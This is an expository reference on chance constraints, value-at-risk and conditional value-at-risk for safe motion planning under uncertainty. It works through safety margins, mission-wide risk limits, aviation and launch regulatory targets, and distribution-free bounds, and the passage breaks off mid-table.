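# Chance constraints and value-at-risk in safe planning under uncertainty

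## What a chance constraint and a value-at-risk limit say

A chance constraint requires a safety condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Value-at-risk is the level that a loss exceeds with at most a stated probability. Chance constraints come from industrial scheduling in the 1950s, and value-at-risk comes from finance. Engineers who plan the movements of vehicles, robots and spacecraft now use both, often to express the same requirement. They need probabilistic limits because wind, wheel slip, sensor noise and model errors push machines off their planned paths, and some of these disturbances have no firm upper limit.

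### A vehicle and a wall

Suppose a vehicle drives along a wall. Its *state* is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as its position and speed. A *disturbance* is a change to the state that the planner neither chooses nor knows in advance. The planner aims for a path *m* metres from the wall, and the true distance follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean *m* and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres.

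Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* that a plan that minimises a cost function tends to press against a boundary, where a tiny perturbation can carry the vehicle across. If the position error is Gaussian and centred on the planned path, a vehicle whose path just touches the boundary has an even chance of being on the wrong side at that moment.

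Moving the path outward lowers the chance of a hit, but no finite distance brings it to zero, because a Gaussian distribution gives some probability to every error, however large. At half a metre, which is five standard deviations, about 3 in 10 million passes would still hit. Real gusts presumably have a maximum strength, but the planner rarely has a figure for it.

If the disturbance does have a known bound, a planner can guarantee safety absolutely by choosing a path that stays safe under every disturbance within the bound. This is called *robust* planning, and it requires a wider margin. For example, if ten independent gusts each shift the vehicle sideways by up to 5 cm in either direction, with all values equally likely, the worst case is a shift of 50 cm towards the wall, so the robust planner keeps 50 cm clear. But the total shift comes within 5 cm of that worst case only about once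 in 3.7 billion runs, and a margin of roughly 27 cm would cover 99.9% of runs.

Control engineers have complained for years that planning for the worst case is too cautious. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) argues for a probabilistic approach because worst cases are often unlikely. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, add that the early robust methods could be so cautious that they left no admissible plan. Several stochastic controllers still rely on worst-case bounds for their guarantees and become more cautious as the assumed bounds widen, according to *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018). Padding a bound for safety therefore makes such a controller more cautious on every run.

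The chance constraint began as an alternative to worst-case planning. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, were scheduling the production of heating oil, for which demand depends on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that their first model for Standard Oil of New Jersey treated nature as an opponent in a game, whose "clairvoyant malevolence" seemed a poor description of weather. Company policy was also to meet all demand, but demand during cold spells had several times exceeded what the company could deliver. The modellers therefore wanted to express policy as a rule that would hold almost always, with emergency measures for the exceptions. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, named the method.

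### The constraint and the quantile

Write x for the planned state and w for the disturbance, and let g(x, w) be a function that is positive when the vehicle breaks the safety condition and zero or negative when it does not. For the wall, g is minus the distance. The chance constraint is then

P(g(x, w) > 0) ≤ ε

where ε is the allowed probability of a violation. The probability runs over the disturbances, and it is only as good as the planner's model of them.

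The function g can describe more than distance to a wall. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) studies a robot arm that pushes an object into a partly filled slot whose exact position is uncertain. The loss is the negative of the smallest safety margin along the whole movement. It measures the depth of the worst violation but not how many violations there are or how long they last, so a designer who cares about duration needs a different g.

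Choosing ε by calculation is harder. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) observe in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that there is "little guidance" on what level to set. In practice, the choice depends on how serious a violation would be. Ono and colleagues give the example of a small automated aircraft taking passengers from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts by way of a scenic area. The plan allows a 1% chance of failing the sightseeing and arrival goals, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

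A chance constraint lets the user directly set a limit on the probability of a violation. An alternative is to put a large penalty on collisions and have the planner minimise expected cost, but Ono and colleagues object that this cannot guarantee any bound on that probability. The penalty provides some level of safety, but the user has to run the planner to find out how much, and has to retune the penalty when the task changes.

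Value-at-risk starts from the same loss and asks a different question about it: how large is the loss if one ignores the worst fraction ε of cases? Formally,

VaR_ε(g) = the smallest number γ for which P(g ≤ γ) ≥ 1 − ε.

This is a quantile of the loss. If an engineer simulates 1,000 passes along the wall and sorts the losses from smallest to largest, the value-at-risk of that sample at ε = 1% is the 990th. Should the 990th loss be zero or less, then at most ten of the simulated passes hit the wall, which is the chance constraint for the sample. The equivalence holds in general, and the proof takes two lines:

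- If P(g > 0) ≤ ε, then P(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε, so γ = 0 qualifies and the smallest qualifying γ is at most 0.
- If VaR_ε(g) ≤ 0, then P(g ≤ 0) ≥ P(g ≤ VaR_ε(g)) ≥ 1 − ε, so P(g > 0) ≤ ε.

Hence "the chance of a violation is at most ε" and "VaR_ε(g) ≤ 0" are equivalent. Sarykalin and colleagues give the result for any loss threshold, including zero. Switching between the two forms doesn't make a plan safer, but value-at-risk is measured in units such as metres, newtons or dollars, so an engineer can also use it to see how much margin is left or missing.

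In this reference, ε is always the small tail probability. Many papers index value-at-risk by the confidence level instead, which is 1 − ε in our notation. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) uses the letter ε for the confidence level when it restates a chance constraint as a value-at-risk limit for a car near pedestrians. Someone who used a tail probability of 0.05 as the confidence level would require the condition to hold only 5% of the time.

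Banks and their regulators developed value-at-risk for their own purposes. Holton (2002), in *History of Value-at-Risk*, finds a rudimentary version in the capital rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission updated in 1980. The required capital was meant to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses a securities firm might suffer in the 30 days it would take to liquidate. J.P. Morgan built a firm-wide system in the late 1980s, and from 1990 its figures went into a report for the bank's daily 4:15 p.m. treasury meeting. The bank published its method as RiskMetrics in October 1994. In 1996 the Basle Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, adopted an amendment that let banks compute capital requirements with their own value-at-risk models. The origin of the name is unclear. People also used "dollars-at-risk" and "capital-at-risk", and Holton suspects that "value"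 won partly because it is vague.

Neither a chance constraint nor the matching value-at-risk limit restricts how bad the remaining cases are. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) describes those cases: it is the average loss in the worst ε fraction. Its formula is

CVaR_ε(g) = the minimum over γ of { γ + E[max(0, g − γ)] / ε }

where E denotes the average over disturbances. The expression takes a threshold γ and adds the average amount by which the loss overshoots it, divided by ε. The value-at-risk is a threshold that makes the sum smallest. For a continuous distribution the overshoot term then equals the average excess in the worst ε of cases, and adding the threshold back gives the average loss there.

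With a finite list of scenarios, the worst ε fraction may include only part of one scenario. Sarykalin and colleagues give an example with six equally likely losses. At ε = 1/3, CVaR is the average of the two largest. At ε = 5/12, the tail contains the two largest and half of the third largest, so the weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. CVaR is never smaller than value-at-risk at the same ε, so a planner that keeps CVaR at or below zero also meets the chance constraint. The CVaR limit is stricter and can rule out plans that the chance constraint allows.

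### The margin for one wall

For a single straight wall and a Gaussian error, the chance constraint turns into an ordinary inequality with no probability left in it. Let the true distance be m + e, where the error e has mean zero and standard deviation σ. The vehicle hits the wall when e < −m. Dividing by σ gives a standard Gaussian variable, so

P(hit) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function, the probability that such a variable falls below a given value. Let z(1 − ε) be the number that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability 1 − ε. By symmetry, Φ(−m/σ) ≤ ε holds exactly when

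m ≥ z(1 − ε) · σ.

The right-hand side is the *safety margin*, the distance by which the planner tightens the constraint to leave room for disturbances. For σ = 0.1 m, the margin is as follows.

| Allowed risk ε | z(1 − ε) | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 0.16 m |
| 1% | 2.326 | 0.23 m |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.31 m |
| 0.001% | 4.265 | 0.43 m |

Under this model, cutting the risk fifty-fold, from 5% to 0.1%, does not quite double the margin. But the risk is sensitive to errors in σ. If the planner keeps a margin of 0.31 m based on a σ of 0.1 m, and the true value is 0.2 m, the chance of a hit is about 6% instead of 0.1%. Both effects come from the thin tail of the Gaussian, where the probability falls quickly as the margin grows relative to σ.

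The margin can also use up all the available space. Suppose a second wall stands opposite the first, leaving the vehicle 0.6 m of free play between them. If a 1% risk is allowed for each wall, the margins take up 0.46 m and leave a strip 0.14 m wide for the planned path. At 0.1% for each wall, the margins need 0.62 m, so no plan exists. *Convex Bound of Nonlinear Dynamical Errors for Covariance Steering* (2025) describes the same trade-off in spacecraft-style covariance control. Gaussian distributions are unbounded, so the user must pick some ε, and too small a choice can make the problem infeasible.

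The derivation carries over to any single linear constraint. If the state has mean x̄ and covariance matrix Σ, and the condition is hᵀx ≤ b, the planner enforces

hᵀx̄ + z(1 − ε) · √(hᵀΣh) ≤ b.

The square root is the standard deviation of the state in the direction that the constraint restricts. For the wall, only error toward or away from it counts. Barbosa and Löfberg use this form and stress that the step from probability to inequality involves no approximation. The general idea goes back to Charnes and Cooper (1963), who looked for conditions under which a chance-constrained problem becomes deterministic in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*.

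### From one moment to a plan

A vehicle has to clear the wall at many moments. Planners usually divide time into steps and look ahead over a fixed number of them, the *horizon* N, which may be much shorter than the whole mission of T steps. Disturbances accumulate over these steps. Suppose each step adds an independent random sideways displacement with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. If the vehicle follows a fixed list of commands, the standard deviation of its sideways position after 16 steps is 0.2 m, and the 1% margin has grown to 0.47 m.

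*Feedback* means choosing the action from what the vehicle has measured so far. If the controller removes half of the measured deviation at every step, the standard deviation settles near 0.058 m and the 1% margin near 0.13 m. A plan that ignores future corrections is therefore far too cautious. However, feedback also makes the commands random, because they now depend on the disturbances. Barbosa and Löfberg note that under Gaussian disturbances a planner with this kind of linear feedback cannot put a hard limit on steering or thrust, and they give the inputs a separate chance constraint.

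A controller using *model predictive control* (MPC) computes a sequence of actions over the horizon, carries out the first one, then gets feedback by measuring the new state and planning again. In stochastic MPC, each plan must satisfy chance constraints.

The margin from the table covers one wall at one step. To limit the chance of touching the wall at *any* step, planners commonly use the *union bound* (Boole's inequality): the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If ε_k is the risk allowed at step k, the risk over the horizon is at most ε_1 + … + ε_N. Twenty steps at 1% each give a bound of 20%. The bound holds however the steps depend on one another, but that dependence affects how close it is to the true risk. The true risk would be 18.2% if the twenty violations were independent, and 1% if a single gust caused either all of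 them or none.

Computing the exact probability of at least one violation requires an integral over all the steps together, which quickly becomes impractical, so the sum of the per-step probabilities is useful even though it can overestimate the risk. For the vehicle with σ = 0.1 m at every step, splitting a 1% limit evenly over all twenty steps allows 0.05% at each, which raises the margin from 0.23 m to 0.33 m.

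## Deciding whether the limit covers a step, a mission or a rate over time

A 1% risk limit is incomplete until the designer states what it covers. It can apply to one wall at one instant, a whole delivery run or a year of driving, and these choices lead to very different levels of safety. In the main options below, g_jk denotes the violation of constraint j at step k and is positive when the vehicle breaks the constraint.

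| What the limit covers | Condition | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint at one step | P(g_jk > 0) ≤ ε_k | Comfort or wear limits, where a brief excess costs little |
| All constraints at one step | P(g_jk > 0 for any j) ≤ ε_k | Docking or touchdown, where position, speed and tilt must be right together |
| Any violation during the mission | P(g_jk > 0 for any j and k) ≤ Δ | Collisions and other events that end the mission |
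| Violations per unit of time | Expected violations in T hours ≤ rate × T | Vehicles and fleets whose work has no fixed end |
| Long-run average | Average of P(violation at step k) over all steps ≤ a | Machines that run for years and recover from each violation |
| Discounted total | Sum of γ^k · P(violation at step k) ≤ e, with γ below 1 | Tasks that may end at any time, or where the near future matters most |

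Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, call the limits in the top three rows individual, stage-wise and mission-wide constraints. They consider mission-wide constraints more meaningful because these directly limit the risk of running the mission. Stage-wise constraints are easier to compute.

### What each limit leaves open

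An individual chance constraint limits the probability of breaking one constraint, so the probability of breaking at least one of several can be higher. A vehicle between two walls with a speed limit has three constraints, and if each may fail with probability 1% at a given step, up to 3% of runs can break at least one at that step. A stage-wise chance constraint limits this combined probability at each step, but it does not limit how the risk builds up over time.

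A mission limit covers both, but it doesn't limit the risk the vehicle faces from its current state once the mission is under way. Wang and Gros point out that an unlucky run can bring the vehicle to a state where its chance of success is lower than the limit requires. For example, suppose a gust pushes the vehicle close to the wall in one run out of twenty, and the chance of a hit is then 15%. If the chance is 0.2% in the other nineteen, the overall risk is 0.94%, so the plan meets a 1% mission limit even though the risk after a gust is 15%.

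A mission limit does not restrict the number of missions. If each mission has a 1% chance of a violation, a vehicle that attempts 200 independent missions has an 87% chance of at least one. A rate limit handles this better because it ties the allowed risk to hours of exposure. However, a rate averaged over a day can still permit a minute of high risk if the rest of the day is safe, and total harm still grows with the size of the fleet.

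A limit on the long-run average is weaker still, because a machine that violates its limit at each of its first million steps and never again has a long-run average violation rate of zero. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists limits on averages, on discounted totals, and on the probability that the accumulated cost exceeds a threshold. The last form suits a constraint such as "no more than five seconds of overheating per run, in 99% of runs", and it amounts to a value-at-risk limit on the total.

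Discounting gives later violations less weight. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, Yan, Goulart and Cannon multiply the violation probability at step k by γ^k and limit the infinite sum. This lets them guarantee that the planner always finds a solution, even when disturbances have no known bound. However, violations far in the future hardly count. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.1, a plan that is safe for 44 steps and then violates the constraint at every step forever still satisfies the condition. *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) describes the discount factor as a trade-off between short-term and long-term behaviour, so γ and the limit both need to be chosen with safety in mind.

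A more natural reading of the discounted sum comes from *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), which notes that discounting is equivalent to adding up violations over a mission of random length, drawn from a geometric distribution. The mission continues after each step with probability γ, so at γ = 0.9 it lasts ten steps on average. This is a reasonable model of some tasks but a poor one for a two-hour flight.

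Expected counts are popular in reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, because expectations add up neatly across steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write a safety constraint. Three of them require safety with probability one, which is generally out of reach when disturbances have no upper limit. The survey also relates counts to mission risk:

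P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ expected number of unsafe steps.

A planner that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below Δ also meets the mission limit, but the converse need not hold. If 1% of runs hit the wall and each of those runs stays in contact for 50 steps, the mission risk is 1% but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) similarly note that, for robots, a suitable limit on cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of a collision, but the two are not equivalent.

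A discounted limit must be tighter to guarantee the same mission risk. Every discount weight over steps 0 to N is at least γ^N, so a discounted limit of γ^N · Δ guarantees a mission risk of at most Δ. For Δ = 0.01 and N = 100, this limit is about 0.0037 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.00000027 at γ = 0.9. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* also tightens its constraints to keep the system safe up to a chosen time.

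### A mission limit as value-at-risk

The equivalence between a chance constraint and a value-at-risk limit carries over to whole missions, provided that the loss describes the whole path. Let

M = the largest value of g_jk over all constraints j and all steps k.

The vehicle breaks some constraint at some step exactly when M is positive. Applying the earlier equivalence to M gives

P(any violation during the mission) ≤ Δ exactly when VaR_Δ(M) ≤ 0.

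To check a mission limit by simulation, an engineer has to record the largest loss in each drive first and then sort those losses across drives. Suppose the engineer simulates 1,000 drives of twenty steps each, and ten drives hit the wall at each step. Sorting the losses separately at each step gives a value-at-risk of zero or less at the 1% level for all twenty steps. But if a different ten drives hit the wall each time, 200 of the 1,000 drives fail.

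Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, stress that limits at each point in time do not bound the risk over the whole trajectory. They first take the maximum over time and obstacles, then limit its conditional value-at-risk. Their original formulation also treats time as continuous, so it accounts for a vehicle clipping the corner of an obstacle between two time steps.

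The constraints inside M may have different units, such as metres of clearance and degrees of tilt. This doesn't affect the value-at-risk condition, because multiplying one constraint by a positive number never changes whether M is above zero. It does affect conditional value-at-risk, which averages the sizes of the violations, so the designer has to decide how many degrees of tilt are as bad as a metre of overlap.

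### Converting between steps and missions

If violations at different steps are independent, a vehicle that is 99% safe at each step has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without a violation.

To go the other way, let S = 1 − Δ be the required mission safety and s the safety at each step, in a plan of N steps that covers the whole mission. By the union bound, the risk of any violation is at most N(1 − s). The mission therefore meets its limit if N(1 − s) ≤ 1 − S, and rearranging gives the per-step bound that Wang and Gros derive:

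s ≥ (N − 1)/N + S/N.

In terms of risk, this is ε ≤ Δ/N. For S = 0.99 and N = 100, each step needs a safety of 0.99 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons and adds the margin for the vehicle beside the wall, assuming a Gaussian error with σ = 0.1 m.

| Steps N | Safety needed per step for S = 0.99 | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.23 m |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.31 m |
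| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.37 m |
| 1,000 | 0.99999 | 0.43 m |
| 10,000 | 0.999999 | 0.48 m |

As N grows, (N − 1)/N approaches 1 and S/N approaches 0, so the required safety per step approaches 1 for any S. Even a mission that only has to succeed half the time needs 99.5% safety at each of 100 steps. Wang and Gros warn that long missions effectively turn the per-step limits into hard constraints, which must hold with probability 1.

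How much the margin must grow with the number of steps, N, depends on the tail of the error distribution. For the vehicle with Gaussian error, going from one step to 10,000 roughly doubles the margin. If the planner knows only the mean and variance of the error, a margin that is safe for every such distribution grows roughly with the square root of N, and the vehicle soon runs out of room.

The union bound is only slightly stricter than necessary when violations are independent. For a 100-step mission that must stay safe with probability 0.99, dividing the allowed risk equally requires a probability of 0.9999 at each step, while the exact requirement is 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.9998995. The bound becomes too strict when violations at neighbouring steps tend to occur together.

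Dividing a mission limit equally among time steps becomes more conservative as the steps get finer. With a 1% limit on a one-minute drive, a planner that checks for collision with the wall ten times a second has 600 steps and can allow a 0.0017% risk at each. If it checks 100 times a second, the allowance falls to 0.00017%, although the drive is no more dangerous. Lew and colleagues note that refining the time steps may leave the planner with no feasible plan. A planner can instead divide the risk unequally among the steps. Wang and Gros mention sharper inequalities that account for some of the correlation between successive states, but they expect some conservativeness to remain.

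### A limit that grows with time

Some machines need both a limit for a single task and a limit on the rate at which they take risks. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, combine the two in what they call an *interval risk bound*:

P(any collision from the start up to step T) ≤ ρ0 + δT

for every T within the task or period. Here ρ0 is a fixed allowance and δ is the extra allowance per step. The two parameters cover three cases:

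- With δ = 0, the bound is a per-task limit, and ρ0 plays the role of Δ.
- With ρ0 = 0, it limits the rate. Setting δ = p/10⁶ allows a collision probability of at most p over a million steps.
- With both above zero, the vehicle starts with some allowance and gains more as it works. Huang and colleagues used ρ0 = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 10⁻⁶ when they tested a full-size autonomous truck among simulated vehicles.

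The value of δ means little without the length of a step. A δ of 10⁻⁶ per step allows a risk of 0.0036 per hour with one-second steps, but 0.072 per hour with twenty steps a second. A designer should choose the hourly limit first and derive δ from it.

All the intervals in the definition begin at the start of the task, so unused risk allowance accumulates. With ρ0 = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a vehicle that takes no risk for 10,000 steps may then take a 1% risk in a single manoeuvre. If that is unacceptable, the designer needs a separate limit per manoeuvre. The bound also stops restricting risk once ρ0 + δT reaches 1, which takes a million steps in this example. To enforce the bound, the planner must track the risk it has already taken, because if it renews the same limit each time it replans, the total risk can exceed the bound.

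### Official target probabilities

The top number often comes from a regulator. Aviation has the best-known figures, and the current US edition is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular in which the Federal Aviation Administration advises manufacturers of large aircraft on how to show compliance. It sets the allowed probability of a failure condition by severity, as an average per flight hour:

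| Severity | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic, meaning multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

Each of these limits applies to a single failure condition in an aircraft system. The FAA does not let manufacturers average a risk over the whole flight when it arises only in part of the flight. If a failure matters only during landing, the manufacturer must apply the limit per flight. An hourly limit would permit ten times as much risk at each landing on a ten-hour flight as on a one-hour flight.

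The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority put the probability of a severe accident at about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and estimated that roughly a tenth of these accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ for all system failures together. It was impractical to analyse every hazard to show that the total stayed below this, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The union bound justifies the same equal division among the steps of a plan. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, could have a total risk of 3 × 10⁻⁷.

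Launch rules use a limit per mission. *Safety criteria*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR, August 2026), allows a launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is at most 10⁻⁴. The risk to any individual member of the public and the probability of hitting an aircraft with dangerous debris must each be at most 10⁻⁶ per launch. Reentries have the same limits.

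An expected number of casualties depends on both the probability of an accident and the number of people it harms. A limit of 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per launch permits one casualty in every 10,000 launches, or a single accident with 100 casualties in every million launches. To convert between the expected number and the probability, an engineer needs the *conditional expected casualties*, the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. *FAA Protection Criteria for FSSystems and Abort* describes the FAA's proposal to use this quantity to decide when a rocket needs a system for aborting its flight.

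Now suppose a planner steers a returning capsule, and a violation means that the capsule leaves its landing corridor. The limit on mission risk follows in four steps:

1. The official limit is 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per reentry.
2. The operator reserves half of this for other hazards, such as toxic release, which leaves 5 × 10⁻⁵.
3. A study of the surrounding area finds 0.01 expected casualties if the capsule leaves the corridor. Dividing gives Δ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.01 = 0.005.
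4. If the planner divides this equally over 100 steps, each gets ε = 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The other limits still apply. At Δ = 0.005, no member of the public may have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming a casualty if the capsule leaves the corridor. The allowed chance is lower if other hazards threaten the same person. The regulation also has a provision against rare but severe accidents. Because 0.01 conditional expected casualties is above its threshold of 10⁻³, the operator must either be able to abort the flight or show that the vehicle is sufficiently reliable.

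The estimate of 0.01 deserves at least as much scrutiny as the planner's disturbance model. If the true figure is 0.1, a planner that uses its full allowance exposes the public to ten times the risk the operator intended.

The EU rules for automated road vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, give an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change this criterion. The amendment also prepares for unlimited production of vehicles with automated valet parking, which the existing scheme limits to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. Because the criterion is an hourly rate for each vehicle, the expected number of deaths rises with fleet size.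 At exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour and 3,000 hours of use per vehicle each year, 1,500 vehicles would cause 0.45 expected deaths annually and a million vehicles would cause 300.

### Are these numbers more than conventions?

One fair objection is that none of these figures measures how much harm is acceptable. The Concorde calculation rests on a rough estimate and an assumed count of 100, and the FAA writes that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". Launch limits have changed with the way regulators group hazards. An earlier version of the Code of Federal Regulations allowed 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties for each hazard. In 2016 the FAA switched to a single limit on the total from three hazards and set separate limits for launch and reentry. Three of the old limits add up to 9 × 10⁻⁵, and the current limit on the total is 10⁻⁴.

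The reply is that the conventions have a basis in accident records. The EU criterion draws on current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. DGITM's *Accident data for safety validation* (2022), a French transport ministry report used in preparing the EU rules, argues that records from conventional vehicles must serve as the reference while automated systems have no track record of their own. Huang and colleagues likewise chose a limit of 10⁻⁶ per manoeuvre in one simulation because it corresponds to about one collision per year of operation, similar to the rate for human drivers in trailer yards. Their planning horizon was 25 seconds, and a year of nonstop driving contains about 1.26 million such periods, so the figures agree. But a truck that works eight hours a day would take three years to do that much driving.

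Accident records show what risks people have tolerated, which is some evidence of what they will accept, but the records do not settle whether the public should demand more from a machine than from a human driver. The FAA keeps the Concorde values because service experience has been acceptable. However, that experience comes from aircraft that also follow fail-safe design rules, under which no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. The same record therefore does not justify using 10⁻⁹ in a planner that lacks comparable backup systems.

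## Choosing a tail bound when a probability model is given

Once a designer has fixed the risk ε for one constraint at one step, the planner must convert it into a safety margin. For a linear constraint, this margin is κσ, where κ = z(1 − ε) if the error is Gaussian and the constraint is a plain chance constraint. The multiplier κ is larger if the planner assumes less about the tail or limits CVaR instead of value-at-risk.

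| What the planner assumes and limits | Formula for κ | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian error, value-at-risk | z(1 − ε) | 1.64 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Gaussian error, CVaR | φ(z(1 − ε)) / ε | 2.06 | 2.67 | 3.37 |
| Gaussian error, entropic value-at-risk | √(2 ln(1/ε)) | 2.45 | 3.03 | 3.72 |
| Symmetric error with a single peak, value-at-risk | √(2/(9ε)) | 2.11 | 4.71 | 14.9 |
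| Known mean and variance only, value-at-risk | √((1 − ε)/ε) | 4.36 | 9.95 | 31.6 |

φ is the standard Gaussian density. The largest multiplier is less than three times the smallest at ε = 5%, but ten times the smallest at ε = 0.1%. With σ = 0.1 m and ε = 0.1%, the vehicle beside the wall needs a margin of 0.31 m using the first row and 3.2 m using the last.

The gap widens because the variance gives little information about rare events. Suppose the planner assumes a Gaussian error, but the true error follows a Laplace distribution with the same σ, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. A margin meant for a 5% risk then gives 4.9%, so the mistake is harmless. A margin meant for 0.1% gives 0.63%, and one meant for 0.001% gives 0.12%, which is 120 times the limit. Stanford's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* call a confidence level of 0.999 meaningless unless the user is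 sure about the tails. The earlier 100-step mission with a 1% limit needs an even higher level, 0.9999, at each step.

### A bound from the mean and variance

State estimators often supply a mean and a covariance and nothing about the tail. *Cantelli's inequality* gives a margin that is safe for any distribution with that mean and variance. Let d be the error towards the wall, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so that the vehicle hits the wall when d exceeds the margin m. The derivation has three steps:

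1. Pick any number u ≥ 0. Whenever d ≥ m, it is also true that (d + u)² ≥ (m + u)².
2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Hence P(d ≥ m) ≤ E[(d + u)²] / (m + u)² = (σ² + u²) / (m + u)².
3. The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/m, where it equals σ² / (σ² + m²).

Writing m = κσ turns the bound into 1/(1 + κ²). This is at most ε exactly when κ ≥ √((1 − ε)/ε).

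No smaller multiplier works if the planner knows only the mean and variance. An error that equals κσ with probability ε and −σ/κ otherwise has mean zero and variance σ², and its larger value lies exactly at the margin. If the planner reduces the margin at all, a distribution of the same form with a slightly higher ε puts its larger value beyond the wall, so the probability of crossing the wall exceeds the original ε.

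For σ = 0.1 m and ε = 0.1%, this worst distribution puts the vehicle 3.2 m too close to the wall once in a thousand runs and 3 mm too far away in all the others. A localisation system that occasionally matches the wrong landmark might produce errors like this, but many small gusts of wind would not. The bound is therefore more relevant when the uncertainty comes from perception software.

Knowing the distribution's shape allows a smaller multiplier. If the distribution is symmetric with a single peak at its mean, Gauss's inequality gives the multipliers in the fourth row of the table. At 5% the multiplier is close to the Gaussian CVaR multiplier, but at 0.1% it is still 14.9, because a symmetric, single-peaked distribution can have fat tails.

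A planner that applies Cantelli's multiplier to a linear constraint enforces

hᵀx̄ + √((1 − ε)/ε) · √(hᵀΣh) ≤ b

and thereby meets the chance constraint for every distribution with mean x̄ and covariance Σ. Such a constraint is *distributionally robust*, and the collection of distributions it covers is its *ambiguity set*. Some reinforcement-learning methods use the same inequality to train policies.

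*Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (Pilipovsky, 2026) uses this constraint in a planner that chooses the path, feedback and duration of the movement together. In one test case, the disturbance grows with speed, so the state does not stay Gaussian even if it starts Gaussian. The planner therefore tracks only the state's mean and covariance. The test system is a point mass with drag that moves along a line in 30 steps, and the probability that its acceleration command ever exceeds 5 units in either direction must stay below 10%.

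Pilipovsky divides this limit equally among the 60 combinations of step and direction, so each gets 0.17%. At that level, Cantelli's multiplier is 24.5 and the Gaussian multiplier is 2.9. Even with an average command of zero, the standard deviation of the command must therefore stay below about 0.2 units, which requires weak feedback. The planner still found solutions, and shortened the movement from 1.60 to 0.99 time units as Pilipovsky raised the weight on speed.

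The safety result is harder to interpret. From 1,000 simulated runs with constant noise, Pilipovsky reports a worst-case command risk of 7.8% and compares it with the 10% limit. But the accompanying formula defines this risk as the largest for any single step and direction, and each of those is allotted only 0.17% of the 10%, in percentage points. If the planner had the right mean and covariance, a margin of 24.5 standard deviations would rule out a risk of 7.8%.

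The covariance can also be wrong. In the test with speed-dependent noise, Pilipovsky compared the planner with a common simplification that fixes the noise at its value on the reference path. The simplified version missed the intended spread of final positions by 0.04, while the full version missed it by 0.002. A distributionally robust constraint does not protect against such an error, because the true distribution then lies outside the ambiguity set.

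### Value-at-risk or CVaR as the safety limit

Designers who have a full distribution still disagree about which quantity to limit. For example, a designer might compare two plans for driving past a wall, with ε = 1% and the loss defined as the depth of overlap with the wall, so clearance is a negative loss.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that hit the wall | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Overlap in those runs | 2 cm | 100 cm |
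| Clearance in all other runs | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| Value-at-risk at 1% | −20 cm | −20 cm |
| CVaR at 1% | −2.4 cm | +28 cm |

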